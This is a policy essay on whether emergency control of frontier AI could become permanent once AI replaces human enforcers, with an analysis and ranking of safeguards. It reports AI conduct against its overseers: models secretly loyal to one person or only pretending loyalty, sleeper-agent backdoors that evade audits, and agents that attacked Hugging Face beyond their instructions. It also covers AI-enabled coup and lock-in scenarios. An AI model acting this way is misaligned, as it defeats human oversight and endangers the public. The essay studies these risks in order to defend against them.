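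How long an emergency measure would need to last to lock in concentrated control over AI depends on when machines could do the work of the people who enforce it. Past emergency measures have varied widely in how long they lasted.

| Measure | How long it lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Federal control of the railways, 1917 | 26 months | Stronger regulation of private railways |
| Government monopoly on civilian reactors, 1946 | 8 years | Monopoly on weapons, secrecy rules |
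| Collection of telephone records, 2001 | 14 years in bulk, 3 more in a narrower form | The FBI's older power to get records |
| Warrantless surveillance of foreigners, 2001 | 25 years so far | Still operating |
| Michigan governor's pandemic orders, 2020 | 7 months | Health department's powers |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate a survival rate. But if such machines were ten years away, only the two surveillance programmes in the table would have lasted long enough, and both gave agencies information rather than control over an industry. Early access to models also starts as a way to get information. But unlike a database of phone calls, a frontier model can do work for whoever has it, so an agency that kept its access for ten years would have a growing share of the power to use AI, even if it never gained the power to stop others from using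 it.

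## Whether control becomes irreversible when enforcement needs few people

The surveillance that Section 702 covers has continued for 25 years, but Congress could still end it. If it did, NSA staff would switch the system off and internet companies would stop handing over messages. Emergency control of AI would also depend on enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, officials and technicians who carry out a ruler's orders. Enforcers can refuse, but the argument for lock-in is that AI could take over their work and always obey. A ruler who no longer needed them could ignore a court, a legislature or an election.

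A refusal can matter even if someone else then carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that night. The departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and within ten months Nixon had left office. If an AI system had handled the dismissal, there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

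### How AI could replace enforcers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. The AI it considers would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the paper was written in April 2025. The paper doesn't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power.

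The most direct way to enforce control with few people is to build AI systems that are loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because many people will press for military and government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is usually also the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask for machines that obey him. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the law may be in dispute. The robots may also lack the facts to judge an order, and whoever controls their information could give them a false account of events.

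The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments may not want AI models that can refuse orders. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could treat a supplier as a risk partly because its model might refuse tasks that the contract allowed. A defence ministry that reasoned this way would prefer models that never refuse, and using them would remove a check on unlawful orders.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company that has already automated its research. He could tell the AI systems doing that research to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to him, and each generation would pass it on to the next. Years later, the military might buy systems that these models designed. Its inspectors might test the systems carefully and still find nothing, because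 the loyalty was introduced long before the military was involved and the inspectors' own AI is weaker than the company's.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. These demonstrations are basic, because a backdoor that responds to a few chosen inputs is much simpler than a system that flexibly pursues its master's interests while appearing to serve someone else. In 2025, adding that kind of secret loyalty to a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Automated research would do this work without human colleagues who might notice.

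Even without AI in the army, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues illustrate what that might mean by dividing the computing power a leading company might have in 2030, about 10^23 operations a second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10^13 to 10^17:

number of copies = 10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million, up to 10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion

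The calculation assumes that AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as a brain does, and nobody knows whether it will. Davidson also estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress in the four months after AI fully automates AI research as it did in three recent years. If so, the four-month lag between closed and open models, which the sceptics rely on, would be a very large gap in ability. Executives and senior officials might cite security to keep the best systems to themselves, and employees replaced by AI would no longer know what those systems could do.

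### What a crisis adds

War, or the threat of it, could lead an army to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out whom they should obey. Davidson and colleagues also expect less scrutiny after a pandemic, natural disaster or political upheaval, when a head of state might use emergency powers to introduce AI across the government. Weapons designers in a hurry reuse software, so a hacker who found one flaw might be able to take over many kinds of weapon at once.

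A leader could even stage the emergency. In another of their scenarios, a president with sole use of the best AI secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The deception might be hard to detect, since outsiders took five days to learn whose agents were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

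Small forces have carried out coups before, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. Davidson explains how this is possible in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the generals in a room, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim starts to come true, even if most of those in the room dislike the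 plot.

Established democracies have the same protection. American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, so a plotter would have to change many soldiers' minds at once. Autonomous weapons would not provide this protection unless someone designed them to. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of an army's machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing when the chain of command was unclear. A cautious designer might well choose inaction as the safe response in that situation, without seeing that it would help a small force take power.

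### How refusals add up

Suppose an order needs 100 units to act, and each complies with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others:

P(all 100 comply) = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If machines that always obeyed replaced 90 of the units, only ten could refuse:

P(all 10 comply) = 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Assuming that soldiers decide independently makes a large force look less dependable than it is, because soldiers hear the same news and talk to one another. Suppose instead that nine orders in ten seem legitimate, and each unit complies with them 99.9% of the time. The tenth order troubles everyone, and each unit's compliance falls to 90.9%. Average compliance is still 99%, but the results are quite different.

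| How the units decide | All of 10 comply | All of 100 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 37% |
| With shared doubts about one order in ten | 93% | 81% |
| As copies of one model, which all decide alike | 99% | 99% |

Averaged over all orders, the size of the force now matters much less. But a large force protects people most when the order is plainly wrong, and an order to seize power is likely to trouble everyone. All units in a force of 100 would comply with that order only about once in 14,000 attempts, while all units in a force of ten would comply 39% of the time.

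Refusals also spread, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a single participant. Suppose that in an army of 100 units, one refuses unprompted, a second refuses once it has seen one refusal, a third once it has seen two, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. If the second unit had waited for two refusals, only the first would have refused. A plotter can hardly know in advance which of these armies he has, and this uncertainty helps deter him.

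Machines would remove much of a leader's uncertainty about whether an order will be obeyed. A general who sounds out his colonels may be arrested, but a leader with a private copy of the army's AI could test the order on it thousands of times in simulation, retraining the model or rewording the order until it complied. The last row of the table also gives some reason for hope, because if every machine ran the same model and that model refused, they would all refuse together.

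### Evidence that refusal matters

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Their data cover 323 campaigns, according to *Why Civil Resistance Works*, an E-International Relations review of their later book.

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons why unarmed movements succeed more often than armed ones. First, an attack on unarmed people is more likely to backfire, since the soldiers and officials ordered to carry it out may stop obeying. Second, soldiers can change sides more safely when the movement is unarmed, because it isn't trying to kill them, whereas an armed movement might not spare a deserter. Stephan and Chenoweth define defection as members of the security forces or civil service withdrawing their support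 from a government, for example by no longer following orders.

The comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns does not isolate the effect of defection by security forces. Nonviolent campaigns may be more common against governments that are already weak, and they also succeed by attracting more participants and foreign support. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns fell short of full success. But if defection explains even part of the gap, automated forces would especially weaken nonviolent movements, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and machines have no such ties. Automation would do less to stop foreign sanctions or to calm a public angered by the violence.

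### Evidence that AI already helps rulers

In China, facial recognition has helped local governments reduce unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats against the authorities between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made the technology, and about one in seven had won a public-security contract. Most of the relevant contracts were with the police and other public-security agencies. One, from Heilongjiang Province in 2018, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people.

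Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because places with more unrest buy more of the technology, a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes protests. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology reduces unrest.

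Beraja and colleagues got around this by using thunder and heavy rain, which affect whether people take to the streets but are outside the control of police. They used the weather to predict how much unrest each prefecture should have had, and found that the prediction held less well where police already had a lot of facial recognition. A stock of the technology one standard deviation larger cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, it cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

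The purchases also led police departments to hire fewer officers a year later and to put more of their new recruits at desks instead of on patrol. Companies that won contracts following unrest benefited too. Within two years, they had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

The evidence is good for this subject, but in two of the four versions of the main test, the one-quarter reduction narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The software they studied identified people for human officers to deal with, so it made a smaller police force more effective, but the officers could still refuse to act.

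### How far enforcement was automated by late 2026

By December 2026, AI had changed how people are watched and identified more than any other part of enforcement. People still did nearly all the physical work of soldiers and police. The American armed forces had about 1.3 million active-duty members, and no country was publicly known to have replaced a large part of its army or police with machines that need no operators.

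Drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, but soldiers prepared and launched them and usually steered them. Some drones could steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cut the radio link. Pentagon policy, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which restricts autonomous weapons without banning them. Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran as a tool for the people fighting it, and Anthropic had refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous weapons. In a June memorandum, Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so these arrangements may not last.

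Someone can also stay in the chain of command without having much chance to refuse. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had recommended as a target. The Israeli army said its systems were only tools for analysts. If Abraham's sources were right, the officers could reject a target but had little time to find a reason to.

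Control over AI might need less physical force than control over a country. If every data centre ran on chips whose licences needed renewing, the engineers who issue the renewals would be the enforcers, and software could replace them long before robots could replace infantry.

### Whether a measure lasts until the machines arrive

If an emergency measure has a 10% chance of repeal each year, its chance of surviving t years is:

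P(survives t years) = 0.9^t

A measure would have a 59% chance of surviving five years and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined median estimate was between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. AI has improved quickly since that survey, but if 2047 were right, a measure adopted in 2026 would have only an 11% chance of surviving until then. So two people with the same political views could disagree widely about lock-in because they expect the technology at different times.

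A constant 10% is too simple, because some measures are much harder to repeal than others. Suppose half have an 18% yearly chance of repeal, like a visible order that angers businesses, and half have a 2% chance, like a secret programme that agencies rely on. The average at the start is still 10%, but the share that survives ten years is:

(0.82^10 + 0.98^10) / 2 ≈ 48%

About six in seven of the surviving powers would be hard to repeal. A ratchet effect that kept only the secret part of each emergency power could therefore still be enough for lock-in.

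Automation will also be gradual. An agency might first automate its analysts, then the staff who check orders, and only much later its guards. Each step would leave fewer people who could carry out a repeal against the agency's wishes, so the yearly chance of a successful repeal would probably fall well before automation was complete. An emergency measure might speed this up by funding the machines.

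### How a regime could outlive its founders

Dictatorships have so far been liable to change after their founders die, because successors want something else and officials reinterpret whatever the founders wrote down. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI as capable as people could remove these causes of change. A regime could store an AI system that understood its founders' aims in detail. Unlike a constitution, it could tell officials what the founders would have wanted in cases they had never considered. It also would not age or come to sympathise with the regime's opponents, as a human judge might.

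Digital storage would keep such a system unchanged for a very long time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy would almost certainly not last a thousand years intact. But if a regime kept five copies in separate places, compared them every year and replaced any that differed from the majority, most of the copies would be corrupted only if at least three failed in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 a year, or about 1% over a thousand years. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and comparing them would not remove a flaw they all shared from the start.

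Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be technically possible for AI-run institutions to pursue fixed aims in this way for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. This depends on people knowing how to build AI that has the intended aims, and on no outside power being strong enough to interfere.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes other ways a regime could last. Lie detection and surveillance could expose disloyal supporters, and permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI than from people. Two powers could also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could escape, even if both came to regret it. Such a treaty might protect people from an international monopoly on AI or make that monopoly permanent.

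Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, called his own discussion of societies that might stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled part of that gap, but it relies on reasoning because no institution of this kind exists to study. Control over frontier AI could do harm even if it lasted a far shorter time. If nobody could undo it for fifty years, most of the adults who first lived under it would die before it ended.

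### What could still undo it

A ruler with an automated army would still need people's cooperation, because people still make and deliver most of the batteries, spare parts, electricity and chips that robots need. This would remain true until AI could also do the work of miners, truck drivers and electricians. According to AXRP, a military government in Ghana eventually returned power to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how the country was run, and soldiers could not run it without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they accept that robots are still far from matching people at every task.

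The need for workers to supply automated forces protects better against lasting control than against a coup. Someone staging a coup could use machines the military already had, so a strike at a chip factory would not immediately affect him. Over several years the strikers would have much more power, unless he could replace them. Governments are also constrained by their need for prosperous citizens to tax, but one that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might disregard public opinion as some oil states do.

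Foreign countries could also intervene, and Davidson and colleagues accept that this could prevent lock-in if a coup's leaders controlled only one country. Their list of successful small coups includes Gabon, where about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in February 1964 (they date it to 1963), but French troops restored him within days. France could send paratroopers to Gabon at little risk, but nobody would do that to the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. A country far ahead in AI might also be able to stop its rivals from catching up. Foreign governments are more likely to limit such a regime's reach, for instance by withholding chips, than to free its citizens.

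AI systems might refuse an unlawful order if their developers had trained them to and nobody had retrained them since. They might also fail. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did something OpenAI had never asked for, and a ruler could not rely on an army that behaved like that. But such a failure would not necessarily return power to the public. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might stage a successful coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for themselves.

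The ruler's own allies may be the best hope of preventing irreversible control. A coup or a permanent emergency needs helpers at the start, including engineers to build the AI systems, officers to accept them and lawyers to defend them. Davidson and colleagues expect that the ruler could later replace all these helpers with AI, even his closest supporters. Helpers who understood this would have a strong reason to break with him while he still needed them, or to insist that no single person could command the systems. But many might not understand it, or might expect to be exceptions. Like the generals in Singh's account, they could also object safely only if enough others joined in.

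## Which safeguards would matter most

Emergency control becomes hard to undo once its holder no longer needs helpers who might refuse. A safeguard therefore has to limit that control earlier, or keep working after the helpers have gone. Three questions help to judge the many proposals:

- Can the safeguard be in place before a crisis? Frightened legislators are more likely to add powers than limits.
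- Can the person it restrains remove it alone? A president can rescind an executive order with a signature but needs Congress to repeal a law.
- Does it still work when few human enforcers are left? A rule that relies on soldiers or officials to refuse an order is no use once machines have replaced them.

### Emergency rules written in advance

In October the Cato Institute proposed four limits on the powers that American governors could claim in an AI emergency:

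- An objective trigger. A governor would need verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company whose system failed. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough.
- Legislative approval. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- A limit on duration. An approved emergency would end on a fixed date, and each renewal would need another vote and new evidence.
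- A limit on scope. The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

The essay cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Given this fear, a governor could easily find support for a declaration, which is a good reason to require evidence as well.

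A state legislature could pass all four limits in an ordinary session, and a governor could not repeal them alone. The trigger needs more work, though. Cato wants experts who are independent of the company, but they would also need protection from dismissal by the governor, whom the rule is meant to restrain. The 14-day vote may not restrain the governor much, because legislators would hold it when they were most afraid. Later votes are a better check because legislators can see by then how the governor has used the powers.

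Congress is considering some similar rules. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a risk of the model helping to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. The company could also challenge the order in court.

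The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it might, because the bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The secretary could also renew a final order on a fresh finding. A provisional order followed by a final one and three renewals would keep a model off the market for 405 days, and Congress would receive copies of the orders but would not have to approve any of them. The fresh votes Cato proposes would be a useful addition.

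The bill's most valuable clause may be the one that lets federal officials restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Officials could still restrict a model by giving another reason, as the Commerce Department did when it used export rules against Anthropic in June. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was revising the bill in November, so the details may change.

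### Why expiry dates and court orders lose force

An expiry date ends an official's legal authority, but people have to act on the change. Suppose an agency's ninety-day control over some data centres runs out. The owners' lawyers tell the engineers to take orders from their own managers again. The agency's staff go home, because they would have no legal protection if they stayed. If the director refuses to leave, the owners go to court, a judge orders him out and marshals go to the building. Federal judges have no police force, and the marshals work for the Justice Department, which the president directs. The judge's order works because the marshals, the staff and the guards all expect one another to obey it.

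If AI systems that obey only the director ran the data centres instead, there would be no staff to go home on day 91. The marshals would have to force their way in, and the judge would have nobody to send if the president had also automated the marshals' work.

Expiry dates therefore help most when they end a measure while people, rather than machines, still carry out the law. They help less when legislators renew measures readily. Suppose a measure needs a new vote every year. If each vote has a 70% chance of passing, the measure has only about a 3% chance of lasting ten years. At 95%, it has about a 60% chance, higher than the 35% for a measure with no expiry date and a steady 10% yearly chance of repeal. Congress kept renewing Section 215 of the Patriot Act for years. Requiring new evidence and a public debate for each renewal would make it harder for legislators to renew out of habit.

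Engineers could also build an expiry date into hardware, for example through chip licences that several key holders must renew. If the licences weren't renewed, the chips would stop working even if no one obeyed a court order.

### Dividing control between institutions

Leicht accepts that the American government will take more control over AI, but he wants civilian agencies to stay involved so that the security agencies don't hold all of it. Congress can oversee civilian agencies more easily. His example is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which seemed likely to close before officials revived it for its expertise. A civilian centre limits the NSA, which cannot close a body in another department, but it limits a president much less, because the president directs both the NSA and the Commerce Department.

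A law is harder for a president to remove, which is one reason Leicht would accept a less polished bill now rather than wait for a better one. But a law can also put an intelligence agency more firmly in charge. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would make developers give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations.

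If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would address Leicht's worry that officials might block a model just by taking their time. In exchange, the NSA would gain a legal right to the access that developers now give voluntarily.

Leicht has high hopes for outside evaluators, who he thinks already know more about testing frontier models than anyone except the developers. If these evaluators grow quickly enough, intelligence agencies can no longer claim that only they can do the testing. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about the most sensitive tests, since the government decides who gets a clearance.

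The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Evaluators would therefore depend on both the company that pays them and the department that licenses them. They also wouldn't be monitoring the government, which is the greater concern here, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An evaluator might catch a company hiding a dangerous model but would have no duty to find out what officials did with it.

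Leicht also suggests an investigative board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines. Congress would have to protect its members, or a president could remove them, as Trump did with members of the privacy oversight board. Leicht would prefer an outside organisation to hold these powers.

Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that no evaluator or investigator is looking for. Leicht wants to protect those who work on joint projects between laboratories and the government, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes letting staff in national-security agencies speak to Congress. Congress could pass such protections now, but when an agency replaces analysts with AI, fewer people are left who could report abuses.

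Leicht admits that none of his remedies is "government-proof" against a truly hostile administration. He thinks most officials don't want the job of controlling AI, so easing the pressure on them may be enough.

### Rules for the AI systems

If AI systems replace people who could refuse unlawful orders, developers could train those systems to refuse such orders too. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend that models refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into another model. Companies already write documents describing how their models should behave, so they could add these rules before a crisis.

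The rules are hard to write, especially for a constitutional crisis in which the law is disputed. Forethought lists open questions about which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break one. A narrower rule against helping to undermine the constitutional order would avoid some of these questions, but it would still be difficult to test whether a model obeyed it.

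Davidson and colleagues expect contracts to help, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. They may not help much, since the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's terms by penalising the company and turning to OpenAI. Forethought adds that government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, so a company may never learn how officials use its model. A procurement law that covered every supplier would be harder to get around, and Congress could include one in the annual defence or intelligence bill.

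Company heads also need oversight. Davidson and colleagues propose requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a version of a model that lacks safeguards. They suspect that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had an easy chance, for instance if an obedient model pointed out that seizing power was the best way to get what they wanted.

Audits for hidden loyalties work better when auditors can see how the developer made the model. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors could also keep a digital fingerprint of the model they examined, a short code computed from its weights. If anyone later altered the weights, the code would no longer match. But a matching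 code doesn't prove that the original model had no hidden loyalties. A company head could also refuse to let auditors in unless a law or contract required access.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage when an audit misses something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering secretly loyal machines, independently of the others. An army with one supplier has a 5% chance that its whole force is disloyal. If four suppliers each provide a quarter, the chance that the whole force is disloyal falls to about one in 160,000, but the chance that at least a quarter of it is disloyal rises:

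1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

Tom Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's machines could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Buying from several suppliers therefore makes an army safer only if the loyal machines will act against the disloyal ones. The suppliers must also be independent, because if they had all used one laboratory's AI to design their products, a single hidden loyalty could reach every machine.

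Legislatures and courts could use AI to watch the executive. Davidson and colleagues want legislators of every party to have access to the strongest AI systems for planning and strategy. Forethought wants judges to become skilled users too, and would require agencies to log their use of AI so that software could flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI leaves written records that other AI can check, which should make it easier to audit than a human official. Congress might learn of an abuse within hours, but someone would still need to act on the warning.

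### Limits on any one commander

A ruler can do without human enforcers only if he can command enough machines himself. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to keep one person from doing so. An army could keep its existing ranks and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general could reach a large force only through other people. If a coup needs a tenth of the machines and no officer commands more than a hundredth, at least ten officers have to join it. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together but take orders only after several people had approved them. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

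Either arrangement would preserve some of the protection that human armies give now. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any rebellion.

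American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Pentagon directive that the executive can rescind at any time. Congress began considering firmer rules in 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval in July. That month, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) warned in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

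The principle of human authority over lethal force also does not limit how much of that force one person controls, because a single general could approve every strike and still satisfy it.

A president might argue that Congress cannot divide a command that the Constitution gives to him. If engineers built the approvals into the weapons, he would also have to get them reprogrammed, which would be difficult as long as no single office could do it.

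### How ready governments are

Even good rules need a government that can carry them out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) piloted a method for identifying the capabilities a government would need. It lists 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which cover loss of control, power concentration, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would help, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects.

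The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one would generally need preparation. Governments seemed least prepared for loss of control and power concentration, while existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber attack. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so lacking any one of them might cause the response to fail.

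These results are illustrative at best. Mengesha and colleagues call their set of ratings underpowered, say they do not hold the results strongly, and do not claim that the ratings are representative. The raters were members of the research team, and they assumed a generally competent government.

They recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand. This would help prevent a scramble for control, but the lead institution might later be reluctant to give control up. In a power-concentration crisis, the lead institution might be the one seizing power, so Congress would need to give that case to a body the president does not control. The pilot also found that the extra capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all ways of containing compute, models, deployments or infrastructure. A government could use the same capabilities to shut down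 its rivals' AI.

Forethought wants someone to draft a plan for a government-led AI project before a crisis happens. The plan would include an expiry date, outside audits, a board that represents several parties, and guarantees of access so that one company could not control everything.

### The first hours and the following months

Dividing authority among several people slows decisions, and an emergency may not allow much time. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped within about two days, so an order that needed five signatures might have come too late if two of the signatories couldn't be reached quickly.

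The Cato Institute answers that its reforms would let a governor act in the first hours. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the secretary skip the usual notice to the company if the danger was too close, but the order would still expire after 45 days. One official can reasonably have the power to order a stop on the first night. By the second week a legislature can vote, and by the second month a judge can hear evidence and outside experts can check the official account of what happened. The early need for speed therefore doesn't justify letting the same official renew the order alone six months later.

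Automated defence is a harder case, because a cyberattack may be over before several people can read a request. A law could let one officer, or a machine under standing orders, block an attack on the country's own networks, while requiring more approvals before anyone struck back or used force at home. The delay would be harmful if striking back was the only way to stop the attack. Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that sacrifice little capability, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

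### A ranking

This ranking is a judgement based mostly on whether a safeguard still works late in automation, when mistakes are hardest to correct.

| Rank | Safeguard | Possible before a crisis? | Can the person it restrains remove it alone? | Works with few enforcers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on automated force per commander | Yes, while such forces are small | Not if it is in law and built into the weapons | Yes |
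| 2 | Models that refuse unlawful orders, with independent audits and several suppliers | Partly, since the methods are immature | A company head could, unless a law prevents it | Yes, until someone retrains the models |
| 3 | Emergency laws with expiry dates and fresh votes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Outside evaluators, and AI for legislatures and courts | Yes | Partly, by withdrawing licences or access | They could detect abuse but not stop it |
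| 5 | Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not if it is in law | Hardly, with few people left to report abuse |
| 6 | Civilian agencies alongside intelligence agencies | Yes | A president could | No |

Limits on automated force rank first because they can pass all three tests and Congress could still write them before the armed forces own many machines capable of such force. Rules for the models rank second because researchers cannot yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model, and whoever controls the weights may be able to train the model not to refuse. Emergency laws fail the last test, but they might end a measure before that test matters.

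This order depends most on the third link, whether control lasts until machines can enforce it. Suppose again that each yearly renewal has a 70% chance of passing. If such machines are thirty years away, the measure will almost certainly have ended by then, and emergency laws should rank first. If they are five years away, the measure has about a one in six chance of still being in force, and the limits on machines matter more.

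Some readers may doubt the fourth link, perhaps because they think foreign states or essential workers could always undo such control. They should also rank emergency laws first and whistleblower protection much higher, because the main danger in their view is years of abuse under a government that people can still remove.
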